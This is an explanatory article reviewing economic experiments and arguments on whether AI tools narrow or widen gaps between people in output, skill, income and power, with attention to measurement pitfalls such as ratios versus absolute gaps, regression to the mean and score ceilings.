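# Whether AI augmentation narrows or widens gaps in human capability and power

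## What would it mean for AI to narrow or widen gaps between people?

AI augmentation is the use of artificial intelligence to help people with tasks they still carry out or direct themselves. People differ in how well they do those tasks, and economists have run many studies of whether AI tools narrow or widen these differences. A related question is whether the same tools spread power more widely or concentrate it among fewer people.

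The evidence seems to point both ways. A cheap AI assistant can bring novices close to the level of experienced workers, but AI also lets a handful of people with a very large budget put thousands of agents to work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer-support workers with two months' experience and an AI assistant that suggested replies did as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six months' experience. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, while the company's staff chose the problems and moved agents between them.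 Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an estimate from inside OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars.

There is no contradiction here, because the two cases concern different gaps.

### Output, skill, income and power

The output gap is the difference in what people produce while they have the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this gap in customer problems solved per hour.

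The skill gap is the difference in what people can do without the tool. A weak writer who hands in good reports with a chatbot's help has closed some of the output gap, but the reports don't show whether the writer's unaided skill has grown by learning from the chatbot's drafts or shrunk from lack of practice.

The income gap is the difference in what people earn, from work and from what they own. The support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers little evidence on this gap because it had no data on individual pay, although managers at the firm guessed that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical worker's take-home pay. Faster workers therefore probably earned somewhat more, at least while the firm left its targets unchanged. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, argues that pay could become more equal among workers while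 total income became less equal. When AI takes over a worker's task, part of the income from production moves from labour to capital, and the owners of capital are mostly people who were already richer.

The power gap is harder to define because theorists disagree about what power is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a long-running dispute between writers who define power as getting someone else to do what you want (*power over*) and those who define it as an ability or capacity to act (*power to*). Steven Lukes and Amy Allen treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will, whereas Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word has two different meanings that no single account should try to join, as an earlier version of the entry reports. Lukes and Allen's view is more convenient for questions about AI. On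 their view, power is the ability to bring about what one wants, and making others comply is one way of doing so.

The distinction matters because AI could increase everyone's power to act at the same time, but when one person gains power over others, someone else has less room to refuse. The support workers are a small example. They solved more problems with the assistant, and they could ignore or edit any of its suggestions. But managers decided who would get it and when, and the firm's contract capped how many workers could have it. Nothing in the study suggests that solving more problems gave the workers a say in any of that.

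### Helping with a task and taking it over

In augmentation, AI helps a person do a task that the person still carries out or directs. In automation, AI or another machine does the task instead. The support assistant is a clear example of augmentation because it showed its suggestions only to the worker, who remained responsible for the conversation. Industrial robots that weld and paint car bodies are a clear example of automation.

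Many cases are harder to classify, because the label depends on what one counts as the task. OpenAI's agents automated the search for a proof, but they also augmented the people who decided which problem was worth the money. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to design such teams of agents carefully, much as they would build a company, and was struck by how little organising OpenAI's staff did. They set goals, changed direction once and had a coding tool carry the best ideas between groups. To those few people this looks like extreme augmentation, though a mathematician who might otherwise have joined the search would reasonably call it automation.

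Firms can also move from augmenting workers to replacing them. A tool that makes each support worker 15 per cent faster augments them at first. If the firm then answers the same number of customers with fewer people, the tool has replaced the workers who leave.

### Ratios and absolute differences

Even with one gap and one tool, whether the gap has narrowed can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose two people do the same job, and a new tool raises the output of both.

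| | Units a day without the tool | Units a day with the tool | Gain in units | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker | 10 | 16 | 6 | 60 |
| Stronger worker | 20 | 28 | 8 | 40 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.75 | | |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 12 | | |

The stronger worker used to make twice as much as the weaker one and now makes 1.75 times as much, so the ratio has fallen, but the absolute gap has grown from 10 units to 12. Both descriptions are correct, so more data would not settle whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

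Let *w* and *s* be the weaker and stronger workers' output before they had the tool, and let *a* and *b* be the units each of them gains. The absolute gap falls when *a* is greater than *b*. The ratio falls when *a/w* is greater than *b/s*, meaning that the weaker worker has the larger percentage gain. Because *w* is smaller than *s*, a tool that narrows the absolute gap also narrows the ratio, as long as nobody's output drops. But a tool can narrow the ratio while widening the absolute gap. In the example, the stronger worker gains 8 units, so this happens when the weaker worker gains between 4 and 8 units. A gain of 6 falls inside that range.

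Researchers tend to report percentages, which can hide this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant helped workers solve an extra 0.30 problems per hour, then converted this to a gain of about 15 per cent over the earlier average of 1.97. The least skilled workers gained a good deal and the most skilled gained almost nothing, so the gap narrowed on either measure. The choice of measure starts to matter when everybody gains substantially.

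The right measure depends on the question. If an employer pays by the piece, the absolute gap determines how much more the stronger worker earns. Economists mostly study wages in logarithms, which amounts to comparing ratios. Sometimes neither measure is much use. For example, an employer with one vacancy may hire the better of two applicants whether the lead is 2 units or 12.

### What economists expected from computers

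Before generative AI, people usually expected new technology to widen gaps. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, meaning change that raises the productivity of skilled workers, and employers' demand for them, more than it does for less skilled workers. It happened because programmers have to spell out every step in conventional software. Computers therefore took over work that people could reduce to rules, such as data entry and bookkeeping, and made programmers, analysts and researchers more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of valve manufacturing by Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, which found that firms that adopted information technology went on to require more skill of their machine operators too.

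Generative AI gave economists a reason to revise that expectation. A language model learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down first. It can pick up habits that good workers could not fully explain, then suggest them to everyone else.

A second strand of the older research concerns automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States from 1980 to 2016. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* puts the contribution of automation technologies over the past four decades at 50 to 70 per cent. The 52 per cent figure depends on a model of how workers who lose tasks compete with other groups for the remaining tasks, so it deserves less confidence than a direct count would.

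Of the 52 percentage points in that estimate, 42 come from lower demand for workers whose tasks machines took over. The other 10 come from the loss of rents, which are pay above what a worker could get elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licence, or an employer who pays extra to keep people motivated. Firms have a stronger reason to automate jobs that pay rents, so machines tended to replace the better jobs open to the groups they affected, and people moved to worse ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest wage losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each exposed group.

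So automation widened the gap between groups and narrowed the gap inside the groups it hit hardest. This goes against a common view that inequality rises at every level at once. The gap inside those groups narrowed because their better-paid members lost ground, so narrowing is not always good news.

### Two ways to find out what a tool does

A simple comparison between people who use AI and people who do not is unreliable, because the two groups differ to begin with. Keen or able people may start using AI first, which would make it look more effective than it is.

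A randomised experiment removes the problem by assigning the tool at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, measured or not. If the groups' later results differ by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the tool.

A staggered rollout is the next best thing. An organisation hands out a tool at different dates for reasons of its own, and researchers use the people who are still waiting as a comparison. At the support firm every worker had to attend a three-hour online training session, and just two trainers from the AI supplier ran all of them. As a result, only 5 per cent of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and 70 per cent had it by January 2021. (The assistant ran on GPT-3, a model several generations old by now.)

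In the firm's raw numbers, workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, and workers who never received it solved 1.7. That difference of 0.8 exaggerates the assistant's effect, because the workers who got it were already solving 2.0 an hour before it arrived. They improved by 0.5, and some of that might have happened anyway, since people get better with practice and some seasons bring easier questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each worker's change with the change over the same months among colleagues without the assistant, and adjusted for time in the job. This method, called difference-in-differences, gave an estimated gain of 0.30 problems an hour.

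The estimate assumes that both sets of workers would have changed in step without the tool, which nobody can check directly. There was some reason to doubt this at the firm, because managers chose who trained first and may have favoured people they expected to do well. When the researchers replaced each worker's start date with the date the first person in the team got access, the estimated effect was larger, at 0.55. The firm had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, which gave similar results to the main study. But the pilot provides weaker support because records of its control group were missing. The researchers had to compare the assisted workers with everyone else who lacked the tool, which loses much of the benefit of randomisation.

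### From output to income, and on to power

Both designs measure how people's work changes when they get a tool but their job stays the same. The hope that AI will be an equaliser depends on much more than this, and Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that it is easy to underestimate how much more.

The main limitation of these experiments is that all participants do the same task, while people in an economy do different ones. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. Because AI is good at memos, the associate may well catch up in an experiment where both draft one, but that result wouldn't show whether the firm will keep hiring associates. Tasks also differ between occupations. If AI helps most with well-paid office work and little with low-paid service work, the gap between occupations can grow even as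 people within each office become more alike. For this reason, GovAI expects productivity gains to favour high earners in the near term. It expects automation to shift income from workers to owners later.

But AI can also lower the expertise that an occupation demands, which lets more people in and holds down pay at the top. In their modelling, Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum find that predicted productivity gains tend to widen wage differences, while easier entry tends to narrow them. The net result depends on which effect is stronger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the support firm might hire more novices now that novices are more productive, or might look for a system to replace them.

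A narrower output gap therefore implies a narrower income gap only if the people studied do comparable work outside the experiment, employers pay for the extra output, the jobs continue to exist, and the gains do not go mainly to whoever owns the technology.

Someone who can do more has more power to act almost by definition, and money buys more of that power, including computing time for agents. Whether this becomes power over other people depends on how far those people can still refuse, and on whether anyone needs their agreement. OpenAI's staff gained no authority over anyone by solving a problem about fluids, but they got an enormous amount of work done without having to recruit thousands of mathematicians, any of whom could have refused.

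## Who gains most when everyone does the same task with the same AI tool?

The output gap is the easiest of these gaps to study, because researchers can give many people the same task and the same tool and record what each person produces. In most of these trials, the weakest performers gain most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, review the research and report that gains are generally larger for people who have little experience or who performed poorly before getting the tool. They also list a smaller set of studies in which stronger or more experienced people gained more.

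### The early trials

The customer-support rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is the best-known case. It covered 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from American small businesses about using the firm's software for payroll, taxes and other tasks. The average gain was 15 per cent, but gains varied widely between workers. The researchers ranked the workers on speed, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction, averaged those ranks over three months, and split the workers into fifths.

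The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36 per cent more problems an hour with the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced workers more broadly gained about 30 per cent. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

Experiments on other kinds of work pointed the same way. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals, some with ChatGPT and some without. As Cruces and colleagues summarise the results, ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by about 0.83, with larger gains for people who had done worse beforehand. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation above the average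 beats about 84 per cent of people.)

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about half of whom worked on developing new products. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, and they were then randomly assigned to continue alone, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 with a short lesson on prompting. Quality scores averaged 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the lesson. Consultants in the bottom half on the first task improved by about 43 per cent, against 17 per cent for the top half. The absolute gap must also have shrunk, because it could only have grown if the top half's initial scores were more than two and a half times the bottom half's, and scores in this group were much closer than that.

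Peng and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers to write a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished twice as quickly as those without it. Cui and colleagues later combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers. Access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26 per cent on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

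These trials used far weaker models than people use in late 2026, so the sizes of the gains are mostly of historical interest, but their direction has held up better.

### People with more and less schooling

All of these early trials compared people within one occupation or a similar professional group, which limits how much they can differ. Boston Consulting Group hires about 1 per cent of its applicants, so even its weaker consultants are strong by most standards. Cruces and colleagues asked whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different amounts of education. Firms are a poor place to study this because hiring has already sorted people by schooling.

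They therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished high school and at most started a further course, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, worked out the cause from a short report with text, a figure and a table, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Random assignment determined who could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

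| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |

Scores are in standard deviations from the average of less educated people without AI. Both groups improved a great deal, but the less educated improved by 0.408 more, which closed about three quarters of the gap. With the assistant, they also did much better than more educated people who worked without it. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance, so it is possible that AI closed the gap entirely.

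The assistant did not have the same equalizing effect on speed. People with more education saved about a minute and a half by using it, and people with less education saved about a minute, on a task that took both groups between ten and eleven minutes without it. The difference in time saved could easily be due to chance.

An AI model (GPT-5-mini) marked the replies and could have favoured text written by another AI model. To check this, two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9. Only 84 per cent of the people with access used the assistant, and about 13 per cent of the comparison group seem to have used some other AI tool against the rules, so the table probably understates the assistant's effect on people who use it.

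### New support workers at Alibaba

The Argentine task took people about ten minutes and had no real customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in the customer service operation of Taobao, Alibaba's online shopping platform. It involved 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and the other 3,045 worked without it. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

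The average effects were modest. Workers with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules determined what workers could offer, so the assistant could improve the conversation without giving them better solutions to propose.

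The averages conceal very different results for strong and weak workers, whom the researchers sorted by their customer ratings over the previous four weeks.

| Baseline rating | Chats in which workers used a suggestion | Estimated effect of access on rating | Average rating before, workers with access | Average rating during, workers with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | 2.184 | 2.981 |
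| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.185 | 2.881 | 3.145 |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.076 | 3.271 | 3.406 |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −0.024 | 3.637 | 3.666 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | 4.008 | 3.846 |

In the Alibaba experiment, the weakest workers used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest, which would narrow the gap even if each use helped everyone equally. At the software firm, by contrast, strong and weak workers followed the suggestions at similar rates. In a survey five months after the Alibaba experiment, 71 per cent of low-ranked workers agreed that the suggestions helped them, compared with 62 per cent of the highest-ranked.

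The losses among the best workers are larger than those Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, and these workers' customers were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the workers' routines. Support workers at Taobao handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones seem to have spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant. They replied more slowly in the later stages, and more of their customers got back in touch within ten minutes. The researchers looked for evidence that the best workers had received worse suggestions, relied on them too readily or taken on more chats, but found little. They think disruption fits the data but don't treat it as proven.

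### How the tool narrows the gap

At the software firm, the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers. Its supplier trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those from top performers. Good support workers tend, for example, to ask more questions before they propose a solution. After the rollout, less skilled workers' messages became more like those of skilled workers. The best workers had little to gain from suggestions based on their own methods.

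Two other findings fit this account. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month improved by close to 25 per cent, while those who followed them least improved by 10 per cent, though the two groups may have differed in other ways too. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, about 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common ones and 11 per cent on the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle the common problems, and the model had few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

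GPT-4.1 had no archive of top performers' replies to draw on in the Argentine experiment. Cruces and colleagues think it helped by making up for what less educated participants had less of, such as practice in organising information and writing a formal reply. Both education groups sent the assistant about three messages and asked for help with a similar share of the task. But more educated participants more often began with a highly specific request and worked through the problem in an orderly way, which may be why some of the gap remained.

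Skill in using AI seems to have mattered more in an experiment on studying. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that people with little prior knowledge benefited more than others from studying with a language model, but only if they were good at working with AI. Novices who lacked that skill gained substantially less. When people studied without the model, those with less knowledge learned more than others because they had more obvious gaps to fill, but gains were more even when people used it. In this experiment, access to AI may therefore have reduced how much studying narrowed the knowledge gap.

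Another explanation is that the AI sometimes does most of the task. In Argentina, 64 per cent of replies from people who used the assistant included a full copy of text it had written, and another 34 per cent used part of its text. Among participants who asked for help with most of the task, those who spent little time on it scored as well as those who spent longer.

Some simple algebra shows why this narrows gaps. Suppose a share *d* of the finished work comes from the AI, at quality *m*, and the rest comes from the worker, whose own quality is *w*. The quality of the result is then

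(1 − *d*)*w* + *dm*.

If a weaker worker of quality *w* and a stronger worker of quality *s* both rely on an AI of quality *m* for a share *d* of the same task, they produce work of quality (1 − *d*)*w* + *dm* and (1 − *d*)*s* + *dm*. The gap between them shrinks from *s* − *w* to (1 − *d*)(*s* − *w*), a reduction proportional to the AI's share of the work, however good or bad the AI is. The weaker worker gains *d*(*m* − *w*) and the stronger gains *d*(*m* − *s*), so the gain is largest for the weakest workers and negative for anyone better than the AI.

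The Argentine results fit this formula if *d* is about 0.74 and *m* about 1.67. The fit alone proves nothing, because both numbers were free to vary. However, participants who relied heavily on the assistant scored about 1.9, which is fairly close to the fitted *m*. The formula could also explain the small losses of the best support workers, who may have accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. But it leaves out judgement, and a worker who could reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones would never lose by having them.

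If the AI does nearly all of the task, the gap in results between users disappears, but the tool is then mostly automating the work rather than augmenting people. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about the experiments it reviews, where novices' gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting" of AI text. Scores in such trials don't show what people can do alone, although less educated participants in Argentina kept a small part of their gain when they answered follow-up questions without the assistant.

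### Regression to the mean

Studies that group people by past performance can find a narrowing where there is none, because of regression to the mean. Suppose two workers each have a true level of 50 points. One has a bad day, scores 40 and is put in the "weak" group. The other has a good day, scores 60 and is put in the "strong" group. The next day is an ordinary one, and both score 50. The "weak" worker has improved by 25 per cent without any help, and a gap of 20 points between two equally able people has vanished. If a tool was introduced between the two days, a researcher could wrongly credit it with closing the gap.

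Randomisation deals with the problem if researchers compare people who started in the same band. Suppose many workers score 40 at first, and some are randomly given the tool. Those without it rebound to 50, and those with it reach 56. Both groups had the same bad luck at first, so the 10-point rebound cancels out and the tool's effect is 6 points, or 12 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 16 points, or 40 per cent.

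Sorting people by something that does not depend on luck also protects against regression to the mean. Education level does not depend on one day's performance, so regression cannot explain the main result in Argentina. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted workers by time in the job. Those with less than a month's experience gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. These figures are more convincing than the ones for skill groups, though the patterns are similar.

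Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted each skill group's raw productivity before and after workers received the assistant. If luck had produced the pattern, the best workers should have declined as the weakest improved, but productivity rose in every group. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could have added to the gains among the weakest workers. The consultant study is more vulnerable to this problem, because its 2023 working paper reported the 43 and 17 per cent gains as improvements on people's own earlier scores.

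The Alibaba estimates need the most caution, even though workers were randomly assigned the assistant. The regression tables in Ni and colleagues list no term for how each fifth's ratings would have changed over time without the tool. Such a regression compares the weakest workers who had the assistant with the general trend among all workers who did not. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out in that trend, so it doesn't capture the weakest workers' rebound from bad luck, and the rebound stays in the estimate. Their ratings rose by 0.797 in the raw data and the estimated effect is 0.812, so the estimate subtracts nothing for a rebound.

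Some rebound is almost certain. Workers received an average of about 37 ratings in the four weeks that determined their group, and individual ratings varied so much that luck would typically shift a worker's average by about 0.3 points. The shift would be larger for workers with fewer ratings, so they are more likely to land in the top or bottom fifth.

The estimate is also suspiciously large. It implies that a worker in the lowest fifth who used the assistant in every chat would gain 2.1 points, from 2.2 to about 4.3. That is higher than the best fifth managed without help, even though the assistant mainly offers suggestions at the start of a chat. The same problem affects the losses at the top, where some workers had probably been lucky with their customers in the weeks before. It may also affect the evidence of disruption. Chats with long absences tend to get low ratings, so workers picked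 for high ratings may have had an unusually calm month.

The assistant probably did help weak workers more. Access to it shortened their chats by 5.7 per cent but had no significant effect on chat length among the top two fifths of workers, and luck with ratings is less likely to distort a measure of speed. It is still unclear how much of the 0.8 points is real. Comparing workers with and without the assistant within each fifth would answer that, and the comparison is easy in a randomised experiment of this size.

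### Scores with a ceiling

A test with a maximum score can also make a tool look more equalising than it is. If a tool improves everyone's work by 30 points on a test out of 100, someone who scored 50 will now get 80. Someone who scored 90 will get only 100, because the test cannot record the other 20 points. The gap appears to halve from 40 to 20, although both people improved by the same amount.

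A ceiling on scores could matter in Argentina, where replies were marked out of 10. With the assistant, 13 per cent of less educated participants and 21 per cent of more educated ones scored between 9.75 and 10. Some of them may have written better replies than the scale could register, so the ceiling may have held back the more educated group more. But the effect would have to be very large to overturn the result. Even if the ceiling had held back only the more educated participants, each of those in the top band would need to have deserved a score almost two standard deviations higher for the original gap to reappear.

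Cruces and colleagues also had an independent researcher compare the replies in pairs and convert the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, and the assistant still narrowed the gap, so the narrowing wasn't simply caused by a maximum score. But we can't infer from this what would happen on a task with more room for excellent work than a reply to a boss about a struggling café.

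At Alibaba, customers could give at most five stars, so the best workers could gain only one point, while the weakest could gain almost three. This limit might hide an improvement among the best workers, but it cannot make their ratings fall. Problems solved per hour, the measure used at the software firm, has no such limit, and the best workers there still did not improve on it.

### What a fixed task leaves out

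Researchers usually choose tasks that AI can help with, which makes a large difference to their results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other half of their consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of those working without AI, 84 per cent reached the right answer, compared with 71 per cent of those using GPT-4 and only 60 per cent of those who also had the added lesson on prompting. The problem looked no harder to the consultants than the tasks on which AI helped. Newer models can do much more, but people still have to guess what the models can't do.

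The tasks also tend to be simple and well defined. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues place more than 70 per cent of the experiments they review in this category, based on how much knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context a person needs. Novices tend to gain most on such tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In Argentina, the researchers had loaded the business report into the assistant beforehand and the boss's email set out the questions to answer, so participants did not have to notice that there was a problem, decide whether it was worth solving or find the relevant figures.

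There must also be a gap for AI to close. Cruces and colleagues designed and tested their task to make sure that education would affect performance without AI. They contrast it with a British study by Haslberger and colleagues (2025), in which, without AI, people with more schooling did no better than those with less, so AI had no education gap to narrow.

When the task is fixed, strong performers cannot do much with the time they save. In ordinary work, a consultant who finishes 25 per cent sooner might take on a harder project or another client, and either could widen the gap again. Trials in which everyone keeps their job also cannot show whether firms will later employ fewer people for the same work.

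According to Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, AI consistently narrows performance gaps, provided that people have a well-defined task the AI can do well and actually use the tool. When Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and let them decide what to ask it, the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

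## When do stronger performers gain more, and why?

Stronger performers gain more from AI in a minority of experiments. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers in the same job. AI narrowed the gap in seven, including the studies of support workers, writers and consultants. It widened the gap in the other three, on small businesses, debating and investment analysis.

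### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and randomly chose which of them got an AI adviser running on GPT-4. Those owners wrote to it on WhatsApp and, as Imas points out, nobody told them what to ask about. The researchers then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

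*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no clear average effect from giving business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. An earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8 per cent. The published version is more cautious about the gain than about the loss, so the safest conclusion is that the adviser affected the two groups differently and probably harmed the weaker one.

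Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, since it would have made the two groups look more alike.

The researchers' explanation changed between versions. Imas, summarising the 2023 version, writes that weaker owners asked for help with harder and more open-ended problems, where the advice was less useful. In the published version, the two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they carried out. Clearer tasks might be enough to help the weaker owners if they were choosing problems that were too hard, but if they were acting on the wrong advice, they would need help assessing it.

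Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers, described the choice to Charter, a publication about work. He imagined ten pieces of advice, of which six are terrible, two neutral and two really good. Suppose following a terrible piece cuts profits by 5 per cent and following a good one raises them by 10 per cent. An owner who can recognise a good piece gains 10 per cent. An owner who picks one at random loses 1 per cent on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = −1) and would be better off ignoring the adviser.

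On a fixed task, AI narrows the gap partly because everyone gets help of about the same quality, *m*. In Kenya, the quality that counted was that of the advice an owner acted on, so *m* differed between owners. Call it *m*ₛ for the stronger owner and *m*𝓌 for the weaker one, and let *s* and *w* be the quality of the decisions they would make alone. If a share *d* of their decisions comes from the AI, the gap between them is

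(1 − *d*)(*s* − *w*) + *d*(*m*ₛ − *m*𝓌).

The AI widens the original gap, *s* − *w*, whenever *m*ₛ − *m*𝓌 is larger than *s* − *w*. This happens when the owners differ more in the advice they act on than in the decisions they would have made without it.

### Debates, where nobody can paste an answer

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports on a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. Everyone first debated once without AI. Half the students, chosen at random, then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds, while the others could use only the ordinary internet. Students debated one on one on topics such as rent control, with three minutes for an opening statement and two for rebuttal. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, marked each speaker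 out of 50 from a recording.

Average scores were 2.2 per cent higher with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8 per cent higher with ChatGPT than without it. For everyone else the difference was 1.5 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

The scholarship result comes from only about nine scholarship holders with ChatGPT and twelve without it (13 and 17 per cent of the 71 students in each group). Roldán-Monés also split all the students by their first-round scores, which is better evidence. The top half gained 2.36 points from ChatGPT, or roughly 8 per cent (elsewhere the paper says 5.2 per cent), and the bottom half gained nothing. These estimates compare students who started in the same half, so luck in the first round should mostly cancel out.

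The judges' marks show that scholarship students improved on four of the five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and their ability to refute an opponent. The only clear improvement among other students was in how well they set out their position. Their marks for credibility fell slightly, though this could be chance. ChatGPT was about four months old at the time and language models often invented references, so a student who could spot dubious evidence probably had an advantage.

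Roldán-Monés suggests that AI narrows gaps when people can copy its answers and widens them when they can't. A debater has to understand an argument well enough to defend it against unscripted objections. Koning similarly argues that in most research that finds narrowing, workers edit the AI's output and use it as their own, whereas in the studies of debates and Kenyan businesses it was only an input.

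In the debates, students with ChatGPT were about 10 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent without it, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. When both students had it, their chances were the same as when neither did. Someone who gains only by beating others may therefore gain nothing once everyone has the tool.

### Similar gains across a broad British sample

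Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found neither a clear narrowing of gaps between groups nor larger gains for the better educated. They recruited 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom who already had a ChatGPT account, encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Participants improved a rude and badly written email, assessed two essays with opposing views on a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text.

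On a five-point scale, ChatGPT raised scores by 0.8 points for the email, 0.4 for the essays and 1.4 for the difficult text. People with and without a university degree gained about the same, and so did professionals and people in other occupations. Cruces and colleagues point out that a later version of this study had no education gap for AI to narrow. This objection is weaker for occupation, because in the 2023 draft professionals and managers without ChatGPT did better than others on the essays and the text. ChatGPT reduced their lead by too little to distinguish from chance.

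Age made more difference. People aged 35 or under had little or no advantage over people aged 51 or over without ChatGPT, but scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than them with it, depending on the task. The gap could be larger in the wider population, because the older participants already had accounts and so were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age.

Haslberger and colleagues also measured the spread of individual scores as a percentage of the average score. This relative spread fell slightly for the email and the difficult text, and rose for the essays. But the averages rose so much that the absolute spread must have grown on all three tasks. For the email, the relative spread fell from 38.3 to 36.2 per cent. If the average rose from 3 points to 3.8, the standard deviation rose from 1.15 to 1.38. With the same 0.8-point gain, it would have risen from any starting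 average possible on a five-point scale. Some of the extra spread may have come from people who ignored the encouragement to use ChatGPT.

The essays were the only task without a right answer, and it was hard to explain to ChatGPT what makes a good assessment. The researchers suspect that people who are good at prompting gain more from ChatGPT on ambiguous tasks. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

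### Skill in questioning and checking the AI

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan tried to find out what distinguishes the people who gain most. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except a language model. On the final test, the students with ChatGPT averaged 56 per cent and those without it 48 per cent.

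Skill in asking ChatGPT precise questions, and in filtering and checking its answers, predicted how much students gained from using it. Students with high grades did not gain noticeably more than students with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject did not predict gains by itself. If this holds more widely, AI could narrow the gap between good and bad students while creating a new one based on skill in using AI.

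There are several reasons for caution. Anand and Idan list this skill among the things students rated in themselves, but elsewhere say they inferred it from behaviour. If students rated themselves, the measure may partly reflect confidence or past use. The course was also about language models, so experienced users may have found the material easier, although the researchers adjusted for an earlier test. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it.

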